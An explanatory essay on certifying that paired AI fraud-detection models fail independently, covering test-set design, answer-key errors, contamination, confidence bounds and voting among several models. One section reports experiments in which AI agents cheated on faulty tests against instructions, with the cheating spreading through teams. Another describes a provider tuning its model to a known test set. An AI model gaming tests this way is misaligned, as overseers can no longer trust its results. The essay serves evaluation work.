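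Even test settings that seem minor can affect the result. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. There were none when the model answered each question independently, but they appeared when all the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. The study concerns links between one model's answers, not between two models, but it means that a test run with one fixed set of examples may partly measure the effect of those examples.

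### Does independence survive contact?

Most tests run the two models separately. In use, one model often receives the other's output, which can create new dependence between their failures.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to see whether cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

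As a rough illustration, two such agents working separately and failing independently would both cheat on 0.5% of problems. If the second always saw the first one's accepted cheats and copied 94% of them, both would cheat on 6.6%, even though neither model had changed. A certificate based on the separate tests would understate the rate of shared cheating by a factor of 13.

Cheating can spread even when it is caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents where nobody's work carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect was much weaker when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. With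 a fresh agent, the rate was 39%, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. When it included one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents with an empty team record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used copies of a single model on one kind of task, so they don't show how often a model from one company would copy a model from another. They also studied cheating, which breaks a rule, while the bank mostly worries about honest mistakes.

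Honest mistakes can spread as well. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small open model answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own. In a control condition, the copies revised for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. After twelve rounds, on questions where the copies had disagreed at first, the three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes with contact, depending on the model, and 1.70 to 2.10 without it. By Kohli's formula for effective votes, contact raised the correlation from between 0.2 and 0.4 to above 0.9.

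For two of the three models, majority answers after shorter debates of three rounds were about one percentage point more accurate than an initial vote. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3 to 7 percentage points more often than in the control condition. Someone who measured only accuracy would have missed this increase in shared errors.

The certificate has to state what each model sees of the other's work, and the auditor has to test the pair under that arrangement. If model B reads model A's verdicts before giving its own, it should also read them in the test, including the wrong ones. The bank would do better to hide each model's verdict from the other until both have answered. It also has to check for indirect contact, such as A's "no fraud found" going into the customer record that B reads before the next payment.

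## Which cases should the models be tested on?

Most of the test cases should be a random sample of the frauds the bank encounters. The auditor should add extra examples of rare and costly frauds, then weight the results so that each kind counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The mix matters because the same two models can look independent on one set of cases and closely linked on another.

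In the earlier example, A and B missed only well-disguised frauds (20% and 30% of them, independently). Only the share of disguised frauds changes from row to row:

| Share of disguised frauds | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Coincident-failure ratio | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.06% | 100 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 0.6% | 10 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 3% | 2 | 0.14 |
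| 100% | 20% | 30% | 6% | 1 | 0 |

If one in ten of the bank's frauds is disguised, the second row gives the true figures. A tester who wanted a demanding test might use only disguised frauds, and would then report that the models fail completely independently and that their joint failure rate is ten times its true value.

Adjusting for difficulty after testing is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed answers from the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. The correlations between models shrank considerably, and some turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from how many models got a question wrong. When they included only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, because any mistake they shared made the question look hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies'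 models. An auditor can measure the joint failure rate without estimating difficulty, but needs the right mix of cases.

### Building the set

A certificate's reference test set is the fixed, documented collection of cases used for its measurements. To build one, the auditor first needs the operational profile, which lists the kinds of fraud the bank encounters and how often each occurs.

The bank's file of known frauds is a biased guide to that profile because it leaves out the frauds nobody noticed. If A and B already screen the payments, those unnoticed frauds are joint failures. Suppose the bank meets 100,000 frauds a year, both models miss 780 of them, and customers report 60% of those. The file then holds 468 joint failures among 99,688 frauds, so the measured rate is 0.47% instead of 0.78%. Investigators could look for the unreported frauds in a random sample of cleared payments, but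 if the bank clears 100 million payments a year, only about one in 320,000 is an unreported fraud. Waiting some months for late complaints and adding frauds that the police or other banks have traced is more practical. The auditor should still say that the measured rate is probably too low.

A random sample also contains few examples of the rare frauds that cost the most. Recall the example in which both models missed 0.1% of stolen-card frauds, which made up 90% of the total, and 1.1% of hijacked-account frauds. If the auditor tests 5,000 of each, the models should jointly miss about 5 card frauds and 55 hijacked accounts. That is 0.6% of the test set, three times the true rate, because the set has far too many hijacked accounts. The auditor corrects this by weighting each result by the real frequency of its class:

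joint failure rate = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1.1% = 0.2%

Recording the weights also lets the auditor update the rate without running new tests. If hijacked accounts grow to 20% of frauds next year, the recalculated rate would be 0.3%.

Scores on hard cases mean little without such weights. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, selected sentences that other models had gotten wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.36 at spotting grammatical errors in those sentences and 0.94 on ordinary ones.

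If the bank asks its fraud investigators to pick hard cases, they may pick ones that are hard for people but not for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 18 models on simple questions of 19 types. The types that people found harder tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects in pictures, which was one of the models' weakest types.

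The auditor could instead look for patterns in past joint failures, but some patterns arise by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes listing the candidate patterns before looking at the errors, selecting the strong ones on part of the data and reporting only those that reappear in the rest. This takes a lot of data. With 150 to 160 cases, the method had an 80% chance of confirming a real pattern only if the error rate among cases that fit the pattern differed from the rate among the other cases by at least about 36 percentage points.

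### When the answer key is wrong

An error in the answer key usually counts against both models. Suppose A and B fail independently, but 1% of the "frauds" in the test set are mislabelled genuine payments. Both models correctly clear these payments, and the auditor records each one as a joint failure. The measured joint failure rate is then 1.06% instead of 0.06%, and the measured failure correlation is 0.28 instead of zero. A 1% labelling error can therefore produce about as much correlation as researchers usually find between real models.

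In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six benchmarks. On one of them, PRISM-Physics, Claude Fable 5 originally scored 7.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 13%, so the two must have failed together at least 79.5% of the time. After the physicists dropped 26 of the 100 questions and the researchers replaced the grader, the models scored 84.8% and 94.6%, so they could fail together at most 5.4% of the time. Across this benchmark and two others drawn from public sources, the physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures and attributed four to the model.

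Many of the errors came from the grader. On another of the six benchmarks, the grading program gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that marked 56% of one model's answers wrong because it couldn't read them. A grader that misreads both models creates false joint failures, while a grader that misreads only one adds failures the other doesn't share, which makes the pair look more independent than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports that an early version of its grader misjudged one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, compared with an average of 5 across all models.

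Mistakes can also pass from one test set to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from older benchmarks in newer ones whose makers had treated the old answers as settled. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The scores of eight models then rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions.

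Not all shared failure comes from errors in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of its questions as possible answer-key errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

An auditor can find some errors in the answer key with little work by rechecking every case that both models failed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, did something similar for questions that at most one model got right. Manual review found two questions with wrong keys in a high-school exam, while the other questions were hard, relied on an image or couldn't be answered on their own. But this check can only lower the measured joint failure rate. If both models give the same wrong answer as the key, the auditor records two successes and doesn't recheck the case. So the auditor should also recheck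 a random sample of the cases that both models passed, using reviewers who don't know what the models answered.

### Contamination and worn-out tests

Public test sets become less useful as models improve and as the answers to their problems end up in training data. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in 2024, and most leading developers came to use it. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it no longer had confidence in the test set.

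OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct programs, for example because the program didn't use a function name that the instructions never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set, and the best models at the time failed 19% of it. Flawed tests could therefore have caused many of the best models' remaining failures, and the models would have shared those failures. As models improve on any test set, they make fewer real mistakes, so errors in the answer key cause a larger share of their failures.

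OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite some of the solutions or problem details, so all three had seen parts of the test in training. Such contamination makes the joint failure rate look too low. Its effect on apparent independence depends on what each model memorised. If A and B both memorised the same half of a test, their joint failure rate on it would halve but their coincident-failure ratio would double. If A memorised one half and B the other, they would never fail together on the test, even if they often did on problems they hadn't seen.

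A newer test isn't necessarily sounder. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI retracted the recommendation. If 30% were broken and the best model passed 80.3%, it passed roughly one task in ten even though the task was broken. Some tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, which would hide joint failures rather than create false ones. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. Fraud investigators could check the bank's labels in the same way.

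The bank has an advantage over the makers of public benchmarks because it keeps seeing new frauds that nobody has published. The auditor can test the models on frauds committed after both finished training. The providers receive every case the auditor sends through their services, so their contracts should forbid them to train on the test cases.

### One try or several

A model can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to decide how many tries to make and how to count them. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and gave each question to each model six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. From the same answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, and the average for those five models was 85.8%. Even a reliable model will sometimes slip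 when it has sixteen chances to do so. (These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had failed.)

When each model is tested several times on the same case, the measured rate of joint failure can depend on how the auditor counts misses. Suppose A misses a particular fraud on three of six tries and B misses it on two. The bank screens each payment once with each model, separately, so the chance that both miss this fraud is 3/6 × 2/6, or one in six. An auditor who counts a model as failing if it ever misses the fraud would record a joint failure, while one who requires it to miss more than half the time would record none. The auditor should instead record one-sixth, which matches how the bank uses the models, and average such fractions over all the cases.

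Small changes in wording also matter. In one group of questions, about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of the question. That version produced 78 failures in 108 tries, and the other three together produced 11. A test that used only one of the other versions would have found almost no shared failure. The auditor should therefore include several versions of a case, such as the same fraud under different merchant names and payment descriptions.

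The models should also answer in the format the bank uses, since *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found joint failures on free-response questions that disappeared when models could choose from a list. The auditor has to decide how to count refusals. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures, but if the bank holds a payment whenever a model refuses to judge it, a refusal is at worst a false alarm.

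### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues devised a way to detect some joint failures when nobody knows the right answers. They ask each model whether a statement is true and, separately, whether its opposite is true. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one.

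To see what this measures, note that a model can accept a false statement in two ways. It can contradict itself by accepting the true statement as well (C), or it can flip the pair by accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one (F). The joint failure rate is the chance that both models accept the false statement, which covers four combinations:

joint failure rate = P(C, C) + P(C, F) + P(F, C) + P(F, F)

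Here P(C, F) is the chance that the first model contradicts itself while the second flips the pair, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The auditor can estimate P(C, C), the chance that both models contradict themselves, without an answer key. The other terms can't be negative, so the joint failure rate is at least P(C, C), which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor.

In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs, so their joint failure rate is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, and these contradictions set a floor of 6% on the joint failure rate. The answers alone don't reveal the other four shared errors, because in those pairs each model's answers are consistent. If both models say that 61 is larger than 72 and deny that it is smaller, their answers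 have the same pattern as those of two models that are right, and an auditor can't tell the difference without knowing which number is larger.

The answers don't give a useful upper limit either. The auditor can conclude only that the models fail together no more often than they accept the same statement. If they accepted the same statement in 95 of the 100 pairs, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from 6% to 95%.

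In experiments on four datasets, the floor caught 71% to 98% of the errors that models shared in their yes-or-no answers, partly because many of the models said yes too readily and so often accepted both statements. With that tendency removed, the floor caught 30% to 78%. It caught as little as 5% with probes of the models' internal activity, when the probes were trained on both statements of each pair. A provider could therefore bring the floor close to zero by training its model to be consistent, without making it more accurate.

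The method also fails if the two statements are not real opposites. For example, "the customer authorised this payment" and "this payment is fraudulent" are both true when a swindler has talked the customer into sending the money. Two models that correctly accepted both would appear to share an error.

If both models accept both "this payment is fraudulent" and "this payment is genuine", they have made a shared error, but the bank can't tell from the contradiction alone whether it is a missed fraud or a false alarm. Nearly all payments are genuine, so nearly all of the contradictions would probably be false alarms. The bank could still run the check on live payments, where it has no labels, and investigate if contradictions suddenly became more common.

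### Secrecy and the right to appeal

A provider that knows the test cases can easily make its model look independent. Suppose the set contains 5,000 frauds, and models A and B both miss 39 of them (0.78%). B's provider can run A on the set to find A's misses, then train B on the 39 cases that both miss. B's miss rate falls from 3% to 2.2%, which looks like an ordinary improvement, while the measured joint failure rate falls to zero. The joint failure rate on new frauds may still be 0.78%. If the certificate limited the failure correlation instead of the joint failure rate, the provider could lower the correlation further by training B to fail on cases that A catches.

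The auditor can check whether a model was tuned to the known cases by comparing its results on them with its results on reworded versions and on new frauds of the same kinds. Keeping the cases secret until after the test is safer, though it won't help if a provider serves auditors a different model from the one its customers get. The bank should not know the cases in advance either, or it could choose the pair of models that happens to do best on them.

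But keeping the answer key secret also hides its mistakes. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers to CritPt, another of the physics benchmarks, so their physicists worked out their own. Against those answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the 70 challenges before anyone had repaired a question. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on all 70, but it doesn't publish its verdicts on individual challenges, so outsiders can't find out why the scores differ. A bank that lost its certificate over a score like that couldn't contest it.

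One compromise is to keep each test set secret while it is in use, then publish it with the answers when a new set replaces it. Before testing, the holder could publish a digital fingerprint of the set, a short code that changes if anyone alters a case, so that others can later confirm which cases were used. During an appeal, an independent expert could examine the disputed cases in confidence. Some secret cases should carry over from one set to the next so that auditors can tell whether a change in the joint failure rate came from the models or from the new cases. Fraud records contain personal data, so the holder would have to remove identifying details before publishing anything. The holder should also follow OpenAI's advice to put published tests behind a password and mark them with a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can use to filter the tests out of training data.

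Rotating test sets uses up cases quickly. If the bank sees 10,000 hijacked-account frauds a year, a single set that includes 5,000 of them uses half the year's supply. Cases of rarer frauds would run out sooner, so banks have good reason to pool them.

### Who should hold the set?

The bank already has the cases and knows its own operational profile, and if it holds the test set, less customer data has to leave the bank. But the bank also wants to pass, and it could leave out awkward cases or let a provider see the test set. It should therefore supply cases without choosing which ones the auditor uses.

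Auditors have less to gain from a pass, although the bank pays them. If every audit firm keeps its own set of test cases, banks can choose the firm with the easiest set, and nobody can compare certificates from different firms. A body that serves the whole sector could solve both problems by collecting rare frauds from many banks and giving every auditor the same test. But a single leak would spoil the test for everyone. Banks would also tend to choose pairs of models that do well on the same cases, so they might all miss the same frauds.

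A regulator doesn't need any bank to pass and may be able to compel all of them to supply cases. But it would probably update the test cases slowly, while criminals change their methods all the time. If the regulator both decided the correct answers and heard appeals against them, a bank with a good complaint would have no independent body to hear it.

AI providers should not hold the test set. In the case of Humanity's First Exam, Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions private, tests its own models on them and uses one of those models as the grader. A rival that did badly could reasonably object, even though there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got the top score.

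The best arrangement is probably for a sector body to keep a shared secret set, the auditor to draw a fresh sample from the bank's own records, and the regulator to hear appeals. The shared set lets a supervisor compare banks and covers frauds any one bank rarely sees. The local sample gives the weights and shows whether the shared results hold for this bank's customers. If the two clearly disagree after weighting, the auditor should go by the local sample, because the certificate is about the frauds this bank meets.

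## How many tests does a certificate need?

From the losses it will accept, the bank worked out that A and B can jointly miss at most 0.2% of frauds. To certify that they meet this limit, an auditor needs about 1,500 known frauds if the test allows no joint misses. A test of about 4,600 is better, because most pairs that deserve to pass would fail the smaller one. If the limit is very low, no affordable test is big enough.

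### From a count to a bound

Suppose the auditor runs both models on 5,000 frauds and both miss the same 2. The measured joint failure rate is 0.04%, but another 5,000 frauds might have produced no joint failures or five, so the certificate has to allow for chance. The standard way to do this is to use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, confidence bound.

The auditor starts with a candidate for the true joint failure rate, say 0.2%, and works out how often a pair with that rate would do at least as well as this one, with 2 or fewer joint misses in 5,000 tests. That would happen only 0.3% of the time, so 0.2% is hard to believe, and the auditor tries lower candidates. At 0.126%, the chance of a result this good reaches 5%. That rate is the 95% upper confidence bound, and the pair passes because it is below the limit.

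In symbols, with x joint misses in n cases, the bound is the rate p for which

sum over i from 0 to x of C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. With no joint misses, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Setting p to 0.2% gives n = 1,497. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the limit.

The method is called exact because it uses these probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. The simplest bell-curve formula is very inaccurate when failures are rare. After a test with no joint misses, it gives an upper bound of zero, however small the test was.

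### Giving a good pair a fair chance

If A and B failed independently, 0.06% of frauds would be missed by both, far below the limit. Yet a test of 1,497 frauds would still produce at least one joint miss 59% of the time, and the auditor would then refuse the certificate.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, distinguish the risk of rejecting a good system from the risk of accepting a bad one. The 95% confidence level controls only the second. To reduce the first, the auditor has to allow some joint misses and use more cases to make up for it:

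| Joint misses allowed | Frauds in the test | Chance that an independent pair passes (0.06%) | Chance that a pair at 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,497 | 41% | 22% |
| 1 | 2,371 | 58% | 31% |
| 2 | 3,146 | 71% | 39% |
| 4 | 4,575 | 86% | 52% |
| 10 | 8,478 | 98% | 77% |

The last column shows a pair with a failure correlation of only 0.017. Its joint failure rate is half the limit, yet it fails the four-miss test about half the time. A pair therefore needs a joint failure rate far below the limit to have a high chance of being certified.

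A pair whose true joint failure rate is 0.2% or more passes any of these tests at most 5% of the time. The share of certificates that are wrong can be higher, because it depends on which pairs are tested. Suppose that of 100 pairs, 90 are just above the limit and 10 are independent. The four-miss test would pass four or five of the 90 and eight or nine of the 10, so about a third of the certificates would be wrong. But the wrongly certified pairs would be only just above the limit. A pair with a joint failure rate of 0.44%, the rate the least correlated pair of Kohli's judges would have at the bank's miss rates, would pass less than once in 50,000 tests.

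### When failures must be very rare

A limit ten times lower needs a test ten times larger. A limit of one in a million requires about three million frauds without a joint miss. The bank sees 100,000 frauds a year, so collecting that many would take 30 years, and both the models and the frauds would have changed long before then. Even a limit of 0.02% on hijacked-account frauds alone would require about 15,000 of them, more than the bank sees in a year.

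Engineers ran into this problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average wait for the first failure would be ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Running ten copies at once would cut the wait to about 114,000 years.

Even a long test can make dependent programs look independent. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Someone could easily take that as evidence of independence, even though joint failures are a thousand times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

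Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a test with no failures. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, someone who started with no opinion about the failure rate should put the chance of a further t hours without failure at t₀ / (t₀ + t). The system therefore has only an even chance of running as long again without failing. Similarly, if the bank sees no joint miss in 1,500 frauds, there is about an even chance of a joint miss in the next 1,500, which the bank will meet within six days.

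Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, points out that cheap computers have made much longer tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the answer key now matter more. It also rejects the idea that their earlier paper set a fixed limit on what testing can show. What an assessor can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. The bank may be able to afford three million queries to a model, but it can't afford three million correctly labelled frauds.

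### Why the auditor can't multiply two measured rates

Measuring how often one model fails takes far fewer cases than measuring how often two fail together. An auditor could use fewer cases by testing each model separately and multiplying the miss rates, but that assumes the models fail independently, which is what the audit is meant to test. Suppose A misses 100 of 5,000 frauds, and B misses 150 of a different 5,000. The 95% upper bounds on their miss rates are 2.36% and 3.43%. Multiplying them gives 0.08%, well below the limit.

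But no fraud was in both tests, so the results don't show whether A and B miss the same ones. If B missed every fraud that A missed, the results of both tests would be unchanged, and the joint failure rate would be about 2%.

Testing each model separately measures only the p1·p2 term of the joint-failure formula. To show that the correlation term is small, the auditor has to measure the joint failure rate, which multiplying the separate rates was supposed to make unnecessary. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three programs run once a second and vote, and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 1%.

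### Cheaper tests and what they cost

The auditor can calculate the joint failure rate without assuming independence by multiplying A's miss rate by the share of A's misses that B also misses. B's answers on frauds that A caught don't affect this rate, so the auditor can run A on every fraud in the test and B only on those A missed. In a test of 4,575 frauds, the auditor would run B on about 92.

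This saves almost all the queries to B, but it doesn't reduce the number of labelled frauds the auditor needs. If A's miss rate were known to be exactly 2%, the auditor would need to show that B misses at most 10% of the frauds A misses. Testing B on 29 of those frauds would be enough if B caught them all, but to find 29, the auditor would have to run A on about 1,450 labelled frauds. The shortcut also doesn't measure B's own miss rate, so the certificate couldn't report it.

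A bank that has used A alone for a year is in a better position, because it already has a file of frauds that got past A. But the file leaves out frauds that nobody reported, and B may be worse at catching those.

An auditor can also reduce the number of tests needed by testing mostly on hard cases. In the earlier example, one fraud in ten is well disguised. If the auditor knew that A and B never both miss an ordinary fraud, the limit of 0.2% overall would become 2% of disguised frauds, and 149 disguised frauds without a joint miss would be enough.

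Without that knowledge, the auditor has to test the ordinary frauds too, and the saving in tests disappears. For example, the auditor could let each group contribute at most 0.1% to the overall rate, and use a 97.5% bound for each so that both hold with 95% confidence. That takes 368 disguised and 3,319 ordinary frauds with no joint misses, or about 3,700 in total, compared with 1,497 for a plain random sample. More refined statistics would narrow the gap, but oversampling is mainly worthwhile when a rare class has its own limit. A random sample of 4,575 frauds would include only about 457 hijacked accounts, and even with no joint misses among them, the upper bound for that class would be 0.65%.

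The auditor could also count earlier evidence. If another bank has already tested the same model versions in the same set-up on 3,000 frauds and found two joint misses, the auditor could add 1,575 new cases and allow two more joint misses. This works only if the other bank's frauds resemble this bank's, and if the auditor didn't choose that bank for its good result.

Evidence about other pairs is much weaker. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. For someone with no prior opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). If a consultancy has put together five pairs and all of them met their limits, the sixth has an 86% chance of meeting its limit, and it would take 18 successes in a row to reach 95%. This calculation also assumes that the sixth pair is like the others, and nobody has a good measure of how alike two software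 projects are. For AI models, a fair reading of earlier evidence might even count against the bank, because most pairs that researchers have measured are too correlated to meet the bank's limit.

### Related cases, wrong labels and repeated attempts

All the sample sizes so far assume that the test cases are unrelated. Frauds often aren't, because one gang may use the same trick hundreds of times. If the 4,575 frauds come from about 457 campaigns of ten, and each model either catches or misses a whole campaign, the auditor effectively has only 457 cases. Finding no joint misses would then give an upper bound of 0.65% on the joint miss rate, instead of 0.07%.

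Usually the overlap within a campaign is only partial. A common approximation is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

where m is the number of frauds per campaign and r is the correlation between joint misses on two frauds from the same campaign. With m = 10 and r = 0.3, the 4,575 frauds are worth about 1,240 unrelated ones, too few to certify the limit even with no joint misses. Several versions of one fraud, or several runs on it, don't count as separate cases either. For the exact bound, the auditor should choose one version and one run of each model in advance, and use the rest to see how stable the answers are.

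Ignoring such links can make a result look much more certain than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested whether voting by three models works better when their errors are less correlated, using all 455 trios that can be formed from 15 models. Each model appears in many trios, so treating the trios as separate pieces of evidence made the confidence interval about three times too narrow.

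Label errors matter more as the limit gets lower. If only one "fraud" in a thousand is a mislabelled genuine payment, an independent pair appears to miss 0.16% of frauds together, and its chance of passing the four-miss test falls from 86% to 15%. The confidence bound doesn't cover this kind of error. In another experiment in the same study, 18 models answered 79 science questions in their own words, and five AI judges marked the answers. The number of questions that every model failed was 10 if a majority of judges had to approve an answer, 3 if one approval was enough, and 19 if all five had to approve. The joint failure rate therefore ranges from 4% to 24% depending on the marking rule, which is wider than the statistical interval of 6% to 22%.

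The bank can also get a certificate by testing enough pairs. If it tests 20 pairs that are all exactly at the limit, at least one has a 64% chance of passing. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor can divide that 5% by the number of pairs and require 99.75% confidence for each. The zero-failure test then needs 2,993 frauds instead of 1,497. That is a small increase for the protection it gives, but the correction works only if the bank tells the auditor about all 20 pairs.

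Extending a failed test has a similar effect. Suppose the auditor planned a test that allows no joint misses, sees one, and adds 874 frauds to reach 2,371, the number required for a test that allows one. Either test is valid if chosen in advance, but switching after a failure raises the chance of passing a pair whose joint miss rate is exactly at the limit from 5% to almost 8%.

### Three or more models

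Suppose the bank adds a third model, C, and gets a certificate for each pair of models, stating that the pair jointly misses at most 0.2% of frauds. The three certificates don't show that C catches any of the frauds that A and B both miss. Together they limit the frauds missed by all three models to 0.2%, but the certificate for A and B already does this on its own, because any fraud that all three miss is also missed by A and B.

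They are even less help if the bank switches to a majority vote, which fails whenever at least two models miss a fraud. Butler and Finelli give the formula:

failure rate of the vote = sum of the three pairs' joint failure rates − 2 × the rate at which all three fail

If each pair of models jointly misses exactly 0.2% of frauds, the vote can miss anywhere from 0.2%, when all three pairs miss the same frauds, to 0.6%, when they all miss different ones. The three certificates together also guarantee only 85% confidence, because each has a 5% risk of error.

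*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* shows how large the gap can be with real models. 67 models all failed on the same 17 of its 330 mathematics problems (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The models came from 21 providers and ranged from small open-weight models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The study predicts this rate from pairs of models by assuming that each model has a hidden score on every problem and fails when the score falls below a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve, and their correlations match how often pairs of models fail together. The predicted rate is 2.1% with one average correlation for all the models. Using a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs raises it only to the 2.3% mentioned earlier.

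The prediction got worse as the group grew. It was right for two models, where it simply reproduces the data, but for all 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction based on the average correlation (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). The study's explanation is that there are some problems every model gets wrong, so the rate at which all models fail can't fall below the share of such problems, however many models are added. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model of shared components has the same kind of floor. The bell-curve model has no floor, so its prediction keeps falling towards zero as models are added.

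An auditor can easily get this calculation badly wrong by using the wrong correlation. It needs the correlation between the hidden scores, which averaged 0.78. The ordinary correlation between the yes/no records, the ρ of the earlier sections, averaged only 0.53. An early version of the analysis used 0.53 and predicted that all the models would fail on just 0.16% of problems. The observed rate was 32 times higher.

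The result also appears on other sets of problems. On harder mathematics, all 67 models failed on the same 13 of 298 problems. On competitive programming, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63, about three times the prediction, though with so few joint failures the true factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6. On a multiple-choice science test, by contrast, each of the 130 questions had at least one correct answer from the 52 models, but the confidence interval for the joint failure rate still runs up to about 3%.

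The study also offers a "certificate", but unlike the bank's, it is meant to show when combining models isn't worth the money. No vote or routing system can pick a right answer if every model is wrong, so the more often they all fail, the less there is to gain. To prove that the gain is small, the buyer has to show that the models all fail at least a certain share of the time, which requires the lower bound. With a lower bound of 3.0%, no way of choosing among the 67 answers could be right more than 97.0% of the time, which is 13.4 percentage points above the best single model.

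A safety certificate has to show that the joint failure rate is below some limit, so it needs the upper bound. For the same 17 failures, the upper bound is 8.1%, or 7.6% if the auditor puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, as in the bank's test. A bank that used the 3.0% in a safety report would be reporting the lowest rate compatible with the data.

### What published claims have looked like

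No certificates of independence exist for comparison, but companies often make a related claim about compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely so that they cost less to run. The claim is that the compressed model performs as well as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 17 such claims from research papers, model documentation and vendors' websites, and found one ineligible.

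None of the other 16 sources set a margin (the largest difference in accuracy that would still count as negligible) in advance. None released the question-by-question results behind its claim, so no outsider could repeat the comparison. Five reported too little for Singh to assess the size of the test, and one of those five used only 250 questions.

For the remaining 11, Singh applied a margin of two percentage points and calculated how many questions a test would need for an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models are within it:

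n = ((1.645 + 0.842)·√d / margin)²

Here d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. At a typical d of 12%, the answer is 1,855 questions. The 11 tests had between 1,838 and 42,701 questions, and ten of them were clearly large enough. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, a compression method, with 1,838 questions against an estimated 2,010. Singh had to estimate d from other models, and a slightly lower value would have made that test large enough too. (Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. The audit was about whether the tests could support them.)

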